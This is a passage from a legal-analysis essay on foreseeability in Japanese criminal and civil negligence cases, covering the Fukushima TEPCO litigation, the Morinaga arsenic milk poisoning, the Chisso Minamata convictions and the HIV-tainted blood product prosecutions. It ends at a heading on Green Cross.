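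Kusano then explained how an earlier report might have prevented the deaths and injuries. Each reactor had to stop at least once every 13 months for a government inspection, and the inspectors had to confirm that it met the technical standards. If the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant from the calculated tsunami, no reactor covered by the order could have passed its inspection until the defences were complete. Within 13 months of the order, all four reactors on the 10-metre ground would have been out of operation. Kusano did not think TEPCO could have finished the defences by March 2011, but he argued that the harm might have been avoided even if the plant lost all power, because the reactors would have been stopped when the tsunami came.

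For this to happen, the minister would have had to issue the order by about 11 February 2010, some 22 months after TEPCO received the calculation. Kusano admitted it was uncertain whether the government would have acted promptly. He said this needed careful study, including whether the government should have issued such an order.

The doubt is substantial. In 2009 the regulator treated the revised forecast only as reference information, and it did not object when TEPCO planned to complete its safety review using the existing method. This suggests that the regulator too might have waited for the Society of Civil Engineers. But it had not seen the 15.7-metre figure, and officials might have found a specific number for one plant harder to set aside than a general forecast.

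Kusano's theory would probably have made foreseeability easier to prove. Sending a report takes very little effort and does not interrupt the power supply, so on the sliding scale a fairly weak warning should be enough to require it. But causation would have been harder to prove than with a shutdown, because the outcome would have depended on what the government did with the report. The prosecution would also have had to show which individuals were responsible for reporting. That would have been hardest in Katsumata's case, since nobody proved that he knew the 15.7-metre figure.

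No court could convict the executives on this basis, because the charge did not include a failure to report. Kusano thought the attorneys could have added it, since it was close enough to the facts already charged, but they had not. He also concluded that the lower courts had made no legal error, because the law did not oblige them to order or encourage the attorneys to change the charge. The final acquittals presumably rule out a second prosecution over the same events, so a criminal court will probably never decide whether failing to report the calculation was negligent.

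## The same tsunami warning in the civil courts

Justice Kusano's theory in the criminal case depended on what the government would have done if TEPCO had reported the 2008 tsunami calculation earlier. The Supreme Court had considered a similar question in 2022, in a suit by residents who said the state should have made TEPCO protect the plant. TEPCO shareholders had also sued five former executives on the company's behalf. Both suits relied on much of the same evidence as the criminal trial, above all the Long-Term Evaluation and the 15.7-metre estimate based on it.

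Plaintiffs in a Japanese civil case must prove the facts to a "high degree of probability", a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The duties also differ. The residents had to show that officials' failure to use their powers was markedly unreasonable, and the shareholders had to show that directors had breached their duty of care to TEPCO.

### Would a government order have kept the water out?

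On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled three to one that the state was not liable. The High Court had earlier ruled for the residents. It found that by the end of 2002 the economy minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level of 10 metres, and that he should have ordered precautions by the end of 2006. It also inferred that an order would have prevented the accident, because the residents had named specific precautions and the state had not shown that these would have failed.

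The Supreme Court majority rejected that inference and did not decide whether the forecast was reliable. They thought that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on it, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the calculated tsunami, because the usual way to protect a reactor from a tsunami before 2011 was to keep water off the site. That wall would mainly have protected the south-eastern side, but much of the water in 2011 came from the eastern side, so the majority concluded that the accident might well have happened anyway.

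The Supreme Court described the 2008 calculation as reasonable, with a margin for the worst case. Seven months later, in the criminal appeal, the Tokyo High Court called it a mix of two incompatible approaches. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the Supreme Court was asking what wave engineers would have designed for once the government had accepted the forecast, whereas the High Court was asking whether the calculation gave executives enough reason to expect such a wave.

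Kusano, who was in the majority, also tried a test of causation that was more generous to the residents. He asked whether the unprotected plant would still have had a similar accident if the 2011 earthquake had been only as large as the forecast predicted. If so, he thought there was a case for making the state pay for that harm. He went through the reactors one by one and found that the plant might well have avoided one. The smaller earthquake would probably not have cut the outside power supply, and the water would have been shallow around reactors 1 and 2. Reactor 3 was drawing power through reactor 2 that day because of work on its own supply, and reactor 4 was not running.

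Kusano wrote that relying on such coincidences made him shudder. He added that they would be strong evidence that the state had neglected its duty, since the plant's safety should not have depended on the maintenance schedule. His analysis also complicates the argument over the warning, because it suggests that the tsunami in dispute might not have caused the disaster.

Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, also in the majority, thought that TEPCO and the government had studied the forecast far too slowly. He also thought that the state should bear the main responsibility for compensating victims, regardless of fault, because nuclear power was national policy. But the residents had sued under a law that required fault. He compared the case to a railway accident that would have been prevented by a safety device that the law did not require at the time and other companies had not fitted. The courts had acquitted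 the JR West executives partly for similar reasons.

### Justice Miura's dissent

Justice Mamoru Miura would have held the state liable. He started from the purpose of the nuclear safety laws, which was to prevent even extremely rare disasters. The regulations required operators to protect a reactor if a tsunami might damage it. Miura read this rule as covering very unlikely tsunamis and as requiring officials to err on the side of safety where the science was uncertain.

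On that reading, the forecast only needed a reasonable scientific basis. Miura thought it had one, because leading experts had examined competing theories before agreeing on the forecast. Its low grades reflected a shortage of data, which he considered normal for rare natural events. He concluded that the minister could have recognised by July 2003 that the plant did not meet the standard, which would have left more than seven years for precautions.

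Miura thought TEPCO would have needed a wall on the eastern side too. The calculation put the water there at around 10 metres, so if the estimate was slightly low, the water could have come over the ground. Because a wall would take years to build, he thought TEPCO should have made the areas containing emergency power equipment watertight in the meantime. He considered it highly probable that both precautions together would have prevented the accident.

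The majority judged what TEPCO would have done mainly by industry practice. Miura objected that no law or guideline set out this practice. Companies had assumed that the ground was high enough, so they had hardly considered how to protect a flooded site, and he did not think their neglect could show that the precautions were unnecessary. In response to Kanno's comparison with a railway, he said that TEPCO already had a legal duty to protect the plant from tsunamis.

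This seems the better view of what the law required. It is less certain that the precautions would have worked. Miura pointed out that the calculation showed water almost 5 metres deep beside one building that housed emergency power equipment. But the calculated depth at the turbine buildings was much lower than the actual depth, so his conclusion depends on the assumption that engineers would have added a generous margin.

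Lower courts have continued to follow the majority. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court cited the 2022 ruling when it found the state not liable to a group of evacuees, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The court ordered TEPCO to pay 103 of them. A nuclear operator is liable for damage from a nuclear accident even if it was not negligent, so their claim against TEPCO did not require proof that the tsunami was foreseeable.

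### The 13-trillion-yen judgment

The shareholders could not rely on that rule, because it applies to the company and not its directors. In July 2022, less than a month after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court decided in their favour. It found the forecast scientifically reliable and TEPCO's delay in acting on it unjustifiable. It ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and Masataka Shimizu, another former president, to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen. More than half was for compensation TEPCO owed to victims, and the rest was for decommissioning the plant and decontaminating land.

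The District Court accepted that TEPCO could have made the plant's buildings watertight in time. It found that the fifth defendant, Akio Komori, had also breached his duty, but it did not hold him liable. His failure to act began only in about July 2010, and the court was not satisfied that precautions ordered that late would have prevented the accident.

Within a few weeks of each other, the Supreme Court found it unlikely that a government order would have led to watertight buildings, and the District Court held four directors liable for not ordering such precautions. The rulings rest on very different views of what engineers before 2011 could reasonably have considered, though they are not strictly contradictory, because a director can have a duty to do something that the industry does not usually do.

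### Why the Tokyo High Court reversed it

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award and dismissed the shareholders' claim. In its judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the court accepted one important part of their case. It was enough if the directors could foresee a tsunami even slightly above the 10-metre ground, rather than one as large as in 2011, because the plant had no protection against a tsunami above that level.

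The shareholders lost because the High Court required a warning strong enough to justify shutting down the plant. The court reasoned that if the directors had to order defences promptly, a tsunami could arrive at any time. Running the plant while TEPCO built the defences would then have meant accepting a possible disaster, so the directors would have had to stop it. They had to be able to defend a shutdown to people worried about the power supply as well as to people worried about an accident.

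The High Court in the shareholders' case gave a much better argument than the criminal courts for treating a shutdown as a heavy burden. The criminal courts had said little about how much electricity TEPCO would have lost. The High Court said that Fukushima Daini, a second plant nearby, would also have had to stop, because the calculated tsunami flooded it too. Together, the two plants generated about 23 per cent of the electricity used each year in TEPCO's area. Fuel for replacement power from thermal stations cost at least ten times as much per unit, so the court expected higher electricity prices as well as supply problems.

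The shareholders replied that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years without a sea wall. The High Court did not believe that anyone before 2011 would have relied on watertight buildings alone against water 3 to 5 metres above the ground. It also saw no realistic prospect that TEPCO could have finished the necessary work by March 2011, even if Muto had ordered it in June 2008.

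That second finding could have supported the result without the broader argument about shutdowns. If only a shutdown could have prevented the accident in time, it makes sense to ask whether the warning justified one. But the court also said that any warning strong enough to require prompt defences must require a shutdown, which overlooks warnings that justify building a wall but not closing the plant. The appointed attorneys had relied on the same link between defences and a shutdown in the criminal appeal. In the shareholders' case, that link helped to show that the executives had no duty to order the defences either.

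### How the forecast could be both reliable and unreliable

Like the court in the criminal appeal, the High Court took the forecast seriously, and it accepted that surveys of experts showed a fair degree of support for it. It held only that the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige the directors to stop the plant.

One reason was that the government's disaster-planning office had doubted the forecast. Shortly before publication, the office objected that the forecasters could not be sure earthquakes would happen in areas with no record of them, and it urged caution about spending heavily on precautions. It would have preferred not to see the forecast published at all. After negotiations, the forecasting body added the warning about errors to the preface. The High Court counted this warning against the shareholders, although a concern about spending is not a scientific reason to think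 the earthquake less likely.

The court also found that a wish to warn the public had influenced the forecast. The experts disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake occurred. The subcommittee's chairman said they had placed it off Sanriku as a second-best solution, and worried that counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the warning. The court was entitled to consider this, since executives deciding whether to close a plant need to know how far a forecast is meant as a precaution. But a member who had thought the earthquake might have started off Hokkaido withdrew that idea in 2003, five years before Muto's briefing, so by the time of the briefing the disagreement was a weaker reason to doubt the forecast than it had been when the experts met.

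Miura and the High Court therefore disagreed less about the seismology than about how much certainty the law required. For Miura, a reasonable scientific basis was enough, because the safety rules were meant to cover rare and uncertain dangers. The High Court required grounds strong enough to justify large and immediate burdens on the public. The same forecast, with the same probability of an earthquake, could meet Miura's test and fail the High Court's, so calling it "reliable" or "unreliable" means little unless one also states the decision it was supposed to support.

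### Does the ruling make liability impossible?

Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the reversal "logically flawed". According to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, he said it meant that nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, because scientists still cannot predict earthquakes and tsunamis. The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

The High Court had partly anticipated this complaint. It said that courts should now accept less specific foreseeability as grounds for holding directors of nuclear companies liable, which puts them under a stricter duty than before 2011. It reasoned, much as Kawai did, that science was unlikely to become much better at predicting tsunamis, so directors would have to plan without precise predictions. Kawai's criticism is therefore too broad as a description of the law for future nuclear accidents.

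The criticism is stronger when applied to how the court treated the period before 2011. The limits of earthquake science were already known then, and the forecasters had pointed them out. The court replied that directors are liable only for fault, and that the danger of nuclear power does not by itself change this. But it was willing to relax the requirement once a disaster had happened. That may be fair to individual directors, who can learn from an accident only after it happens, but it gives little protection against the first catastrophe of its kind.

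### How far the civil and criminal standards now differ

After the reversal, the executives had won in both the civil and the criminal courts, though the standards of proof still differed. The High Court rejected parts of the executives' evidence. Muto had testified that his briefing on 10 June 2008 never reached the subject of possible defences, but the court believed the staff, who said they had explained why defences were needed. It also found that Japan Atomic Power had started work in December 2008 that partly took the forecast into account at its Tokai No. 2 plant, and that people at that company had questioned TEPCO's delay.

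These findings did not help the shareholders, because the decisive question was how strong a warning the law required. A lower standard of proof makes it easier to establish what a director was told, but it does not settle whether that information was enough to require action. On that question, the High Court took nearly the same view as the criminal courts.

The High Court's test in the shareholders' case may be harder to meet in one respect than the criminal courts' sliding scale, which allows a weaker warning to justify a lighter precaution. The court seems to require enough evidence for a shutdown before directors must promptly order any defence against water above the 10-metre ground. If other courts adopt that reasoning, shareholders could find it difficult to hold directors liable even for neglecting cheap precautions, despite the lower standard of proof in civil cases.

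## Morinaga milk and Minamata: convictions without knowing the exact poison

A scientific dispute helped the defendants in the TEPCO cases, but gaps in scientific knowledge have not always helped defendants in Japan. Courts convicted a production manager at the dairy company Morinaga and two senior managers of the chemical company Chisso, although none of them knew which poison was involved when they made the decisions that led to the deaths.

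### How arsenic got into the milk

In 1955 infants in western Japan fell ill after drinking powdered milk from Morinaga's factory in Tokushima. Shi puts the toll at 49 deaths and 725 injuries, but in 1956 the government counted about 130 deaths and more than 12,000 people poisoned.

Since around 1953 the factory had added about one gram of disodium phosphate to every ten kilograms of milk to make the powder dissolve better. Japanese manufacturers sold most of this chemical for boiler cleaners and detergents, and many did not know that anyone put it in food. According to Nakajima's 2013 thesis on the case, *科学技術のリスク評価における非専門家の役割*, the factory used a laboratory-grade product for its trial runs but switched to an ungraded one for full production.

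In its 1966 judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the Takamatsu High Court traced the poison to a plant that made alumina from bauxite, where a waste deposit built up inside the pipes. A drug company called Matsuno acquired some of the deposit through intermediaries, had it bleached and sold it as disodium phosphate. The product was only about 2 per cent disodium phosphate and between 4.2 and 6.3 per cent arsenic. The court accepted that an additive with up to 0.03 per cent arsenic was safe in the milk, so Matsuno's product had at least 140 times that limit. Morinaga's local supplier delivered 260 kilograms of it between April and July 1955, and the factory used it without a chemical test.

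### From unease to a cheap precaution

Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the production manager with professional negligence. The Tokushima District Court acquitted both in 1963. Industrial-grade disodium phosphate had been safe until then, the supplier had a good record, and the managers had no particular reason to suspect a substitute.

The Takamatsu High Court agreed with much of this but overturned the acquittals. It found that genuine disodium phosphate would not contain a harmful amount of arsenic even if the manufacturer used the worst available method. It also accepted that nobody could have foreseen Matsuno's product, a compound that Japanese chemists had never studied. But it thought the managers only had to foresee that a supplier might deliver some other substance under the name of disodium phosphate. The court said everyday experience showed that such mistakes happen,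 and it gave three fatal examples. A trader had sold arsenic as baking soda, a doctor had injected eye drops from a box labelled as a glucose preparation, and a pharmacist had made up a sedative with strychnine from a mislabelled packet.

The court thought this danger was practically confined to the industrial grade. Manufacturers guaranteed the contents of the medicinal and laboratory grades and sealed the containers. The industrial grade had no official standard until 1955, and its makers hardly ever tested it. Witnesses from the chemical and food industries said food companies should use a certified grade, even though they knew genuine industrial disodium phosphate was harmless.

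Morinaga's head office had told its factories the same. Its technical director testified that the aim was only to improve quality. The court did not believe him, because head office told factories to use the medicinal grade first even though the laboratory grade was purer and easier to buy. The court inferred that head office was also worried about the weak guarantee on industrial chemicals.

The court reasoned that people hesitate to eat something made for another purpose until they know where it came from, and that "this unease is precisely the foresight of danger". The factory should therefore have ordered a certified grade or, if it used the industrial one, tested every container. It already had a laboratory with the basic equipment. In a passage Shi quotes, the court added that neither precaution needed much money, labour or complicated apparatus. Food regulations did not yet require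 a certified grade, but the court held that obeying them was not enough.

The Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the defendants' appeal in 1969, and the case went back to the Tokushima District Court. On 28 November 1973 the court sentenced the production manager to three years' imprisonment but did not convict the factory manager.

The Tokushima court followed Fujiki and turned the reasoning about unease into a general rule. If a manager could not rule out "a certain kind of danger," the law could require him to take whatever precaution would remove the unease. The court would treat the actual harm as foreseeable if that precaution would have prevented it and the harm was not entirely different in kind from what people feared. These conditions limit the rule somewhat, as in Fujiki's example of the untested fish.

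### Did the conviction need the unease theory?

Some scholars who insist on concrete foreseeability still support the conviction. Fumiaki Uchida argued that a food manufacturer, unlike an ordinary person, could predict what might happen if infants drank something never intended as food. Manabe pointed to the head office's policy and to the factory's failure to tell the supplier what the chemical was for.

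Shi finds these arguments unconvincing. Matsuno's product carried the usual label, and no evidence showed that it looked very different from earlier deliveries. Experience in making food does not help anyone notice a supplier's mistake. If the cheaper grade is harmless, a policy of buying a better one does not make the danger more foreseeable. Ken Naito, another critic, saw no strong connection in ordinary experience between receiving the wrong chemical and killing someone. The small dose supports his view, because at one part in 10,000 many wrong chemicals would have harmed nobody.

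Yuji Inoue also objected to the precaution. A fear that suppliers mix things up would seem to justify chemically testing every delivery of every ingredient, which might be far too much to ask. The Takamatsu High Court reasonably answered that ingredients made for food come from people who know that someone will eat them, whereas most makers of disodium phosphate thought they were supplying boiler cleaner. That is a good reason to check this additive before others, but it does not show that a poisonous substitute was likely.

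The conviction therefore seems easier to defend as a judgment about careless purchasing than as an application of concrete foreseeability. Fujiki did not regard Morinaga as a true example of the unknown dangers that worried him. Shi reports that he thought the side effects of new drugs were a better example.

Shi also doubts that the courts matched a light precaution to slight foreseeability. The courts relied heavily on the idea that a food manufacturer guarantees its customers' safety, and Shi thinks this could justify precautions that were not especially easy. Okabe still cites the 1973 judgment for the view that foreseeability matters as the basis for a duty to take precautions, and he thinks the Supreme Court fully adopted that view in the JR West case.

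### Why the Chisso prosecution came so late

Doctors and officials recognised Minamata disease in 1956, in a coastal town in Kumamoto where Chisso ran a chemical plant. The disease damages the central nervous system, and its victims had eaten fish from the sea nearby. Researchers first suspected an infection and then considered several elements, including manganese, selenium and thallium. A group at Kumamoto University identified organic mercury as the likely cause in July 1959, but others disputed this. One rival theory was that the disease came from munitions dumped at the end of the war. The government did not officially accept that methylmercury from the plant caused the disease until September 1968. Four months earlier, Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde, which had produced the methylmercury as a by-product.

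The criminal case concerned the plant manager Eiichi Nishida's decision in August 1958 to move the outlet for the acetaldehyde waste from Minamata Bay to the mouth of the Minamata River. The new outlet came into use that September. According to the Fukuoka High Court's appeal judgment, also published by the Courts of Japan, 88 people around the bay developed the disease between 1953 and 1958. North of the river mouth there had been only one case, a child whose mother had eaten fish from the bay, but twelve people there fell ill in 1959.

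This change gave the courts good evidence that the new outlet had caused the later illnesses. The defence objected that a pattern among many people could not prove what had harmed a particular victim. The High Court replied that the trial court had also considered medical evidence and evidence of what each victim or the victim's mother had eaten.

Prosecutors indicted Nishida and Kiichi Yoshioka, Chisso's former president, on 4 May 1976, more than 17 years after Chisso moved the outlet. In *川本裁判の展開と影響*, Togo lists the pursuit of Chisso's criminal liability among the effects of the prosecution of Teruo Kawamoto, a patients' leader accused of injuring Chisso employees.

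The charge named seven victims. Four had died in 1959, and a fifth was born with the disease that September. The other two were a fisherman who fell ill in 1959 and died in December 1971, and a child born with the disease in August 1960 who died in June 1973, aged 12. On 22 March 1979 the Kumamoto District Court convicted both defendants over these two deaths and sentenced each to two years in prison, suspended for three years. It held that the time limit had expired for the other five. These included the fisherman's son, who had worked with his father and fallen ill in the same summer, but had died in 1959.

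The Fukuoka High Court upheld the convictions in 1982, and the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the final appeals on 29 February 1988. The justices thought the lower courts had been wrong about the time limit, which should have run from the last death for all seven victims. Prosecutors had not appealed on that point, so the mistake did not affect the result. The justices also ruled that the delay before the indictment was not excessive, because it had been hard to work out what had happened in an unprecedented pollution case.

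The justices rejected the defence's further argument that nobody could be guilty of killing a child who was poisoned before birth. They reasoned that the law treats a foetus as part of its mother, so the waste had injured one person and caused the death of another. They did not discuss foreseeability, so the Fukuoka High Court gave the most authoritative account of what the managers had to foresee.

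### What Chisso's managers had to foresee

The defence argued that the managers were guilty only if they could have foreseen that the waste contained the particular chemical that causes the disease's symptoms. Nobody had identified that chemical by August 1958, so on this argument they could not be guilty.

The Fukuoka High Court rejected this. It was enough to foresee that people might develop Minamata disease, and be injured or die, from eating fish contaminated by some poison in the plant's waste water. The managers did not need to know that the poison was methylmercury. The court reasoned that someone who could foresee this much would know not to release the waste. This standard is sensible, because knowing the name of the chemical would not have changed what the managers had to do.

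The defence also argued that the trial court had convicted the managers on mere unease, because it required them to have foreseen only that "some" chemical was responsible. The High Court agreed that "general or abstract" unease is not enough, and said it was applying the usual test of concrete foreseeability.

The evidence supports that description. On 24 June 1958 a Health Ministry official told a parliamentary committee that the disease came from eating fish contaminated by a chemical, and that investigators had established the plant's waste water as the source. On 7 July the ministry wrote more cautiously to the Kumamoto authorities that research pointed to a poison in the plant's waste. Nishida read the committee's minutes and received the letter, and Yoshioka read about both statements in the newspapers. So by mid-July both men had heard where the poison came from and how it reached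 people. Investigators had also ruled out a slaughterhouse, undersea springs and wartime munitions as sources. Nishida approved the new outlet about three weeks later.

Yoshioka argued that as president he had only general authority over the company and had not discharged anything himself. Nishida could approve works of this size on his own, and Yoshioka received a copy of the approval only in September. The High Court held that Yoshioka should then have stopped the discharge. It compared deciding on the discharge to pressing a button that starts machinery, because the workers who ran the drains made no real choice of their own. The JR West presidents had also left a technical decision to a subordinate, but nobody had warned them about the curve, whereas Yoshioka knew that officials had blamed this plant.

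The High Court was less convincing about the child born with the disease. It said anyone could easily have guessed that contaminated fish eaten by a pregnant woman would harm the foetus. Yet researchers did not report this form of the disease to the Japanese Society of Pathology until April 1963, and the child's doctors believed the condition was cerebral palsy until a month before the death. If specialists took years to recognise the connection, it probably was not obvious to two managers in 1958. It would have been simpler for the court to rely on the principle that a defendant need not foresee exactly who will be harmed, although poisoning through the placenta was arguably a new way of causing harm, not just harm to a new kind of victim.

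Apart from that point, the Minamata courts seem to have made little use of the unease theory. How much the theory conflicts with such a conviction depends on how one reads Fujiki. According to Shi, Yasuhiro Kanrei argues that Fujiki treated known and unknown dangers differently. For known dangers, on this reading, Fujiki required a link to a definite harm, much as the courts do. Either theory could then support the Chisso convictions, because the managers knew that the waste was dangerous. Others, including Makoto Ida, think Fujiki's original theory did not require that link and needs correcting. Shi thinks there is evidence for both readings.

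This disagreement matters more for Morinaga than for Minamata. Shi accepts that even concrete foreseeability required foreseeing only that "something harmful" might get into the milk. The problem was the lack of evidence that this was at all likely, whereas Chisso's managers had been told that the waste was already making people ill.

### An illness that had already begun

Dozens of people were already ill and officials had named the probable source, so the Chisso managers did not have to predict a disaster that had never happened. Nobody knew which chemical was responsible, but that did not make further illness less likely. In the TEPCO case, seismologists disagreed about whether the earthquake could happen off Fukushima at all, so the likelihood of harm was itself uncertain.

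The Fukuoka High Court said almost nothing about what it would have cost Chisso to stop releasing the waste. If the only way had been to close the plant, the sliding scale that later courts used would have required strong evidence, and the court could have pointed to the existing patients and the official statements. But Chisso had other options. In October 1959 it began pumping the acetaldehyde waste back into the plant, although some still seeped through the ground to the sea. At the very least, Nishida could have refused to send the waste to a stretch of coast where people were still healthy.

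The Morinaga case is closer to the problem of predicting a first disaster, because arsenic in disodium phosphate had never poisoned anyone before 1955. The court convicted the production manager because the precaution cost almost nothing and because it accepted a sense of unease as enough to show foreseeability. Courts have since rejected that theory, so it is doubtful that they would convict on similar evidence today, even if the neglected precaution were very cheap.

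## HIV-tainted blood products: three prosecutions with different results

In the 1980s, Japanese patients caught HIV from blood products used to stop bleeding. Prosecutors charged a physician, three drug company executives and a health ministry official with professional negligence causing death. All the charges concerned two patients, one treated at Teikyo University Hospital in Tokyo in May and June 1985 and the other at Osaka Medical College Hospital in April 1986. The trial courts convicted everyone charged over the Osaka patient and nobody charged over the Teikyo patient. In the ten months between the two treatments, the evidence of danger had grown and safer products had come on the market.

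### How HIV got into the products

People with haemophilia bleed for a long time because they lack a clotting protein, factor VIII in haemophilia A and factor IX in haemophilia B. Doctors replaced the missing protein with concentrates made from donated plasma, much of it from the United States. In a magazine discussion, *日本の司法は地に落ちたのか!* (2001), the doctor Takahiro Sugiyama explained that manufacturers pooled plasma from 5,000 to 10,000 people, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Surgeons also gave factor IX to patients with liver disease, because a damaged liver makes too little clotting protein.

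Doctors could instead use cryoprecipitate, an older preparation made from Japanese donors' blood. Manufacturers could also heat the concentrates to kill viruses, a method Japanese companies at first studied mainly to protect against hepatitis B.

In July 1982 the US Centers for Disease Control reported that three haemophilia patients had developed a rare pneumonia after their immune systems failed, and that something in blood products might be the cause. American regulators approved a heat-treated concentrate in March 1983, according to Justice Niro Shimada's dissent in a later libel case. That June, Japan's health ministry set up a research group on AIDS under Takeshi Abe, a haemophilia specialist at Teikyo University. In September, according to Masao Niwa's 1997 study of the prosecutions, *日本における薬害エイズ*, a subcommittee rejected both emergency imports of heat-treated products and a return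 to cryoprecipitate. Trials of heat-treated products began in Japan in February 1984.

By the end of May 1996, unheated concentrates had infected 1,868 people in Japan with HIV, and 438 of them had died. The state and five manufacturers had settled the first civil suits that March. According to the health ministry's summary, each victim received 45 million yen, and about 1,400 had settled by the end of 2025. Niwa warned that the public expected the criminal trials to uncover the whole truth about the disaster, even though the trials could examine only the acts charged.

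### Abe and the Teikyo patient

The Teikyo patient was a man with haemophilia who had bleeding in his wrist. Between 12 May and 7 June 1985, one of Abe's subordinates gave him three injections of unheated factor VIII. He died of AIDS in December 1991. Prosecutors argued that Abe, who set the department's treatment policy, should have switched to cryoprecipitate or withheld the concentrate from patients with minor bleeding. They also pointed out that tests in 1984 had found HIV infection in 23 of 48 of Abe's haemophilia patients. The Japan Times' *HIV debacle may get Abe three years* (2000) reports that they asked for three years in prison.

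The Tokyo District Court acquitted Abe on 28 March 2001. Its reasoning, which Okabe quotes, divides the danger into three steps: an injection infects the patient, the infection develops into AIDS, and the patient dies of AIDS. The charge alleged that Abe could foresee a "high probability" of infection and that "many" infected patients would develop AIDS. The court agreed that he could and did foresee that most people with AIDS would die. It also found that he knew an injection could infect a patient, who might then develop AIDS and die. But it did not accept that he could have known that infection was highly likely, or that many infected patients would develop AIDS.

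This gap between possible and probable reflected the state of the science. HIV can take up to ten years to cause AIDS, and researchers learned only in the late 1980s that most infected people would develop it. In the largest study presented at an international conference in Atlanta in April 1985, 7 to 14 per cent of people with antibodies to the virus had developed AIDS. If 48 per cent of patients were infected, as at Teikyo, and 7 to 14 per cent of those developed AIDS, about 3 to 7 per cent of all patients would develop it. That is only a rough guide to this patient's risk. Three injections carried less risk of infection than the years of treatment the Teikyo patients had received, but the Atlanta figure understated the risk of AIDS because many infections were recent.

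The court concluded that Abe had judged the danger to be real but fairly unlikely. It then asked whether a danger of that degree obliged him to stop using the product. This was an early version of the sliding scale that Justice Onuki later applied to JR West. The court said a doctor would be guilty if the treatment he chose was too dangerous for its benefits and an ordinary haemophilia specialist in his position would not have chosen it. The court meant a specialist who acted rationally, so in principle common practice could not excuse an irrational choice.

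In this case the court found that most specialists would not have withheld the product. Most Japanese hospitals were using unheated concentrates at the time, according to the Japan Times editorial *Not guilty is not innocent* (2001). Cryoprecipitate had medical drawbacks, according to a Chuo University law exercise based on the case. The ministry did not approve heated factor VIII until 1 July 1985, 24 days after the last injection. The World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended heated or similarly treated products on 19 April, but the issue of the Japanese medical journal that reported this was dated 8 June, the day after the last injection.

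### Was the acquittal right?

Yoshiko Sakurai, a journalist who followed the trial, complained that the court had wrongly treated Abe as an ordinary specialist. In *人間の視点を欠いた薬害エイズ安部氏無罪判決は誤りである* (2001), she pointed out that he had led the ministry's research group, that about half his patients had tested positive, and that two of them had died by November 1984. Abe had sued Sakurai for libel, so she was not a neutral observer. In 2003 the Tokyo High Court ordered her to pay him 4 million yen, but the Supreme Court later overturned the award.

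Her objection is partly mistaken, because the court's standard was an ordinary specialist "in the defendant's position", so the court could consider what Abe knew. A fairer question is whether it gave that knowledge enough weight. Some Japanese doctors still thought in 1986 or 1987 that nobody knew what a positive test meant, or that few haemophilia patients with antibodies would develop AIDS. Abe had less reason for such optimism, because two of his own patients had died.

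Critics also objected that the court wrote little about the decision to give this patient this product. In the magazine discussion, which Sakurai chaired, a lawyer with haemophilia said that a wrist bleed was very minor and that doctors had known this patient did not have HIV. Tsutomu Shimizu, a lawyer for infected patients, said that Teikyo could easily have obtained cryoprecipitate and was already testing a heated concentrate. He complained that the judges had debated infection rates instead of asking whether the hospital should have exposed this man to any risk.

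This seems the most serious criticism, because it applies the court's own test of weighing benefit against danger. The benefit of treating a wrist with this product was small compared with its benefit in a brain haemorrhage. Repeated bleeding into a joint can cripple a person with haemophilia, so leaving the wrist untreated also carried a risk, but cryoprecipitate could have reduced it. Matsumura's lawyers argued in the ministry case that a rule allowing unheated products only when life was in danger would have been unworkable. That may be true of a national rule, but the argument is weaker when applied to one hospital's decision about one patient.

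Sakurai compared the court's reliance on unsettled science to refusing to put out a house fire until someone had found its cause. As in the Minamata case, a defendant does not need to know exactly how something causes harm to see that it is dangerous. But the Tokyo court accepted that the danger was foreseeable without requiring that knowledge, and used the scientific uncertainty only to judge how great the danger had seemed in 1985.

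The comparison with other specialists has another weakness. Sugiyama said that unheated concentrates were much more profitable for hospitals than cryoprecipitate, and Sakurai complained that the court had ignored this. The profit does not prove that Abe was careless, but if it helped to make the concentrates popular, their use by most hospitals is weaker evidence that a rational doctor would have used them.

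Supporters of the acquittal can reply that prosecutors judged a medical decision after it had led to the worst possible result. Ibuki Saga (2025), in *医療事故に対する過失犯の成否*, warns that such prosecutions can make doctors unwilling to treat patients and hospitals reluctant to investigate mistakes, though he opposes special rules for medical accidents. Even Sugiyama, who thought the treatment indefensible, admitted that people partly judge medicine by results and might have criticised his own methods if the results had been different.

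No higher court ruled on these arguments. Prosecutors appealed, and the Tokyo High Court allowed a patient to testify, which Sakurai says the trial court had not done. The High Court suspended the case on 23 February 2004 because Abe had severe dementia, as Sakurai reported in *公判停止で『永久の沈黙』* (2004). The method the trial court used in acquitting Abe has still had a lasting influence.

### What changed in ten months

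The Osaka patient did not have haemophilia. He had an operation for swollen veins in his oesophagus, caused by liver disease, and his doctors gave him three bottles of Christmassin between 1 and 3 April 1986. The Osaka company Green Cross made this unheated factor IX product partly from American plasma. The patient had developed AIDS by September 1993 and died in December 1995.

| Date | Evidence of danger | Safer products in Japan |
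|---|---|---|
| September 1984 | 23 of 48 Teikyo patients test positive | Cryoprecipitate; heated concentrates in trials |
| April 1985 | WHO recommends heated or similarly treated products | No change |
| 12 May to 7 June 1985: Teikyo patient treated | Ministry committee confirms AIDS in three haemophilia patients | Heated factor VIII awaiting approval |
| July and August 1985 | Committee confirms two more cases | Heated factor VIII approved and on sale |
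| December 1985 | Ministry's advisers say unheated products should go once heated ones are approved | Heated factor IX approved |
| January 1986 | 14 AIDS cases in Japan, seven of them haemophilia patients | Two companies selling heated factor IX |
| 1 to 3 April 1986: Osaka patient treated | No major change | Green Cross has more heated factor IX than it needs |

The evidence of the danger and the availability of safer alternatives improved together, so the verdicts alone cannot show which mattered more. The courts' reasons suggest that the alternatives did. In early 1986 many experts still underestimated how many infected people would develop AIDS, but doctors could already get the benefits of the concentrate without most of the danger.

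### Why Green Cross had no excuse

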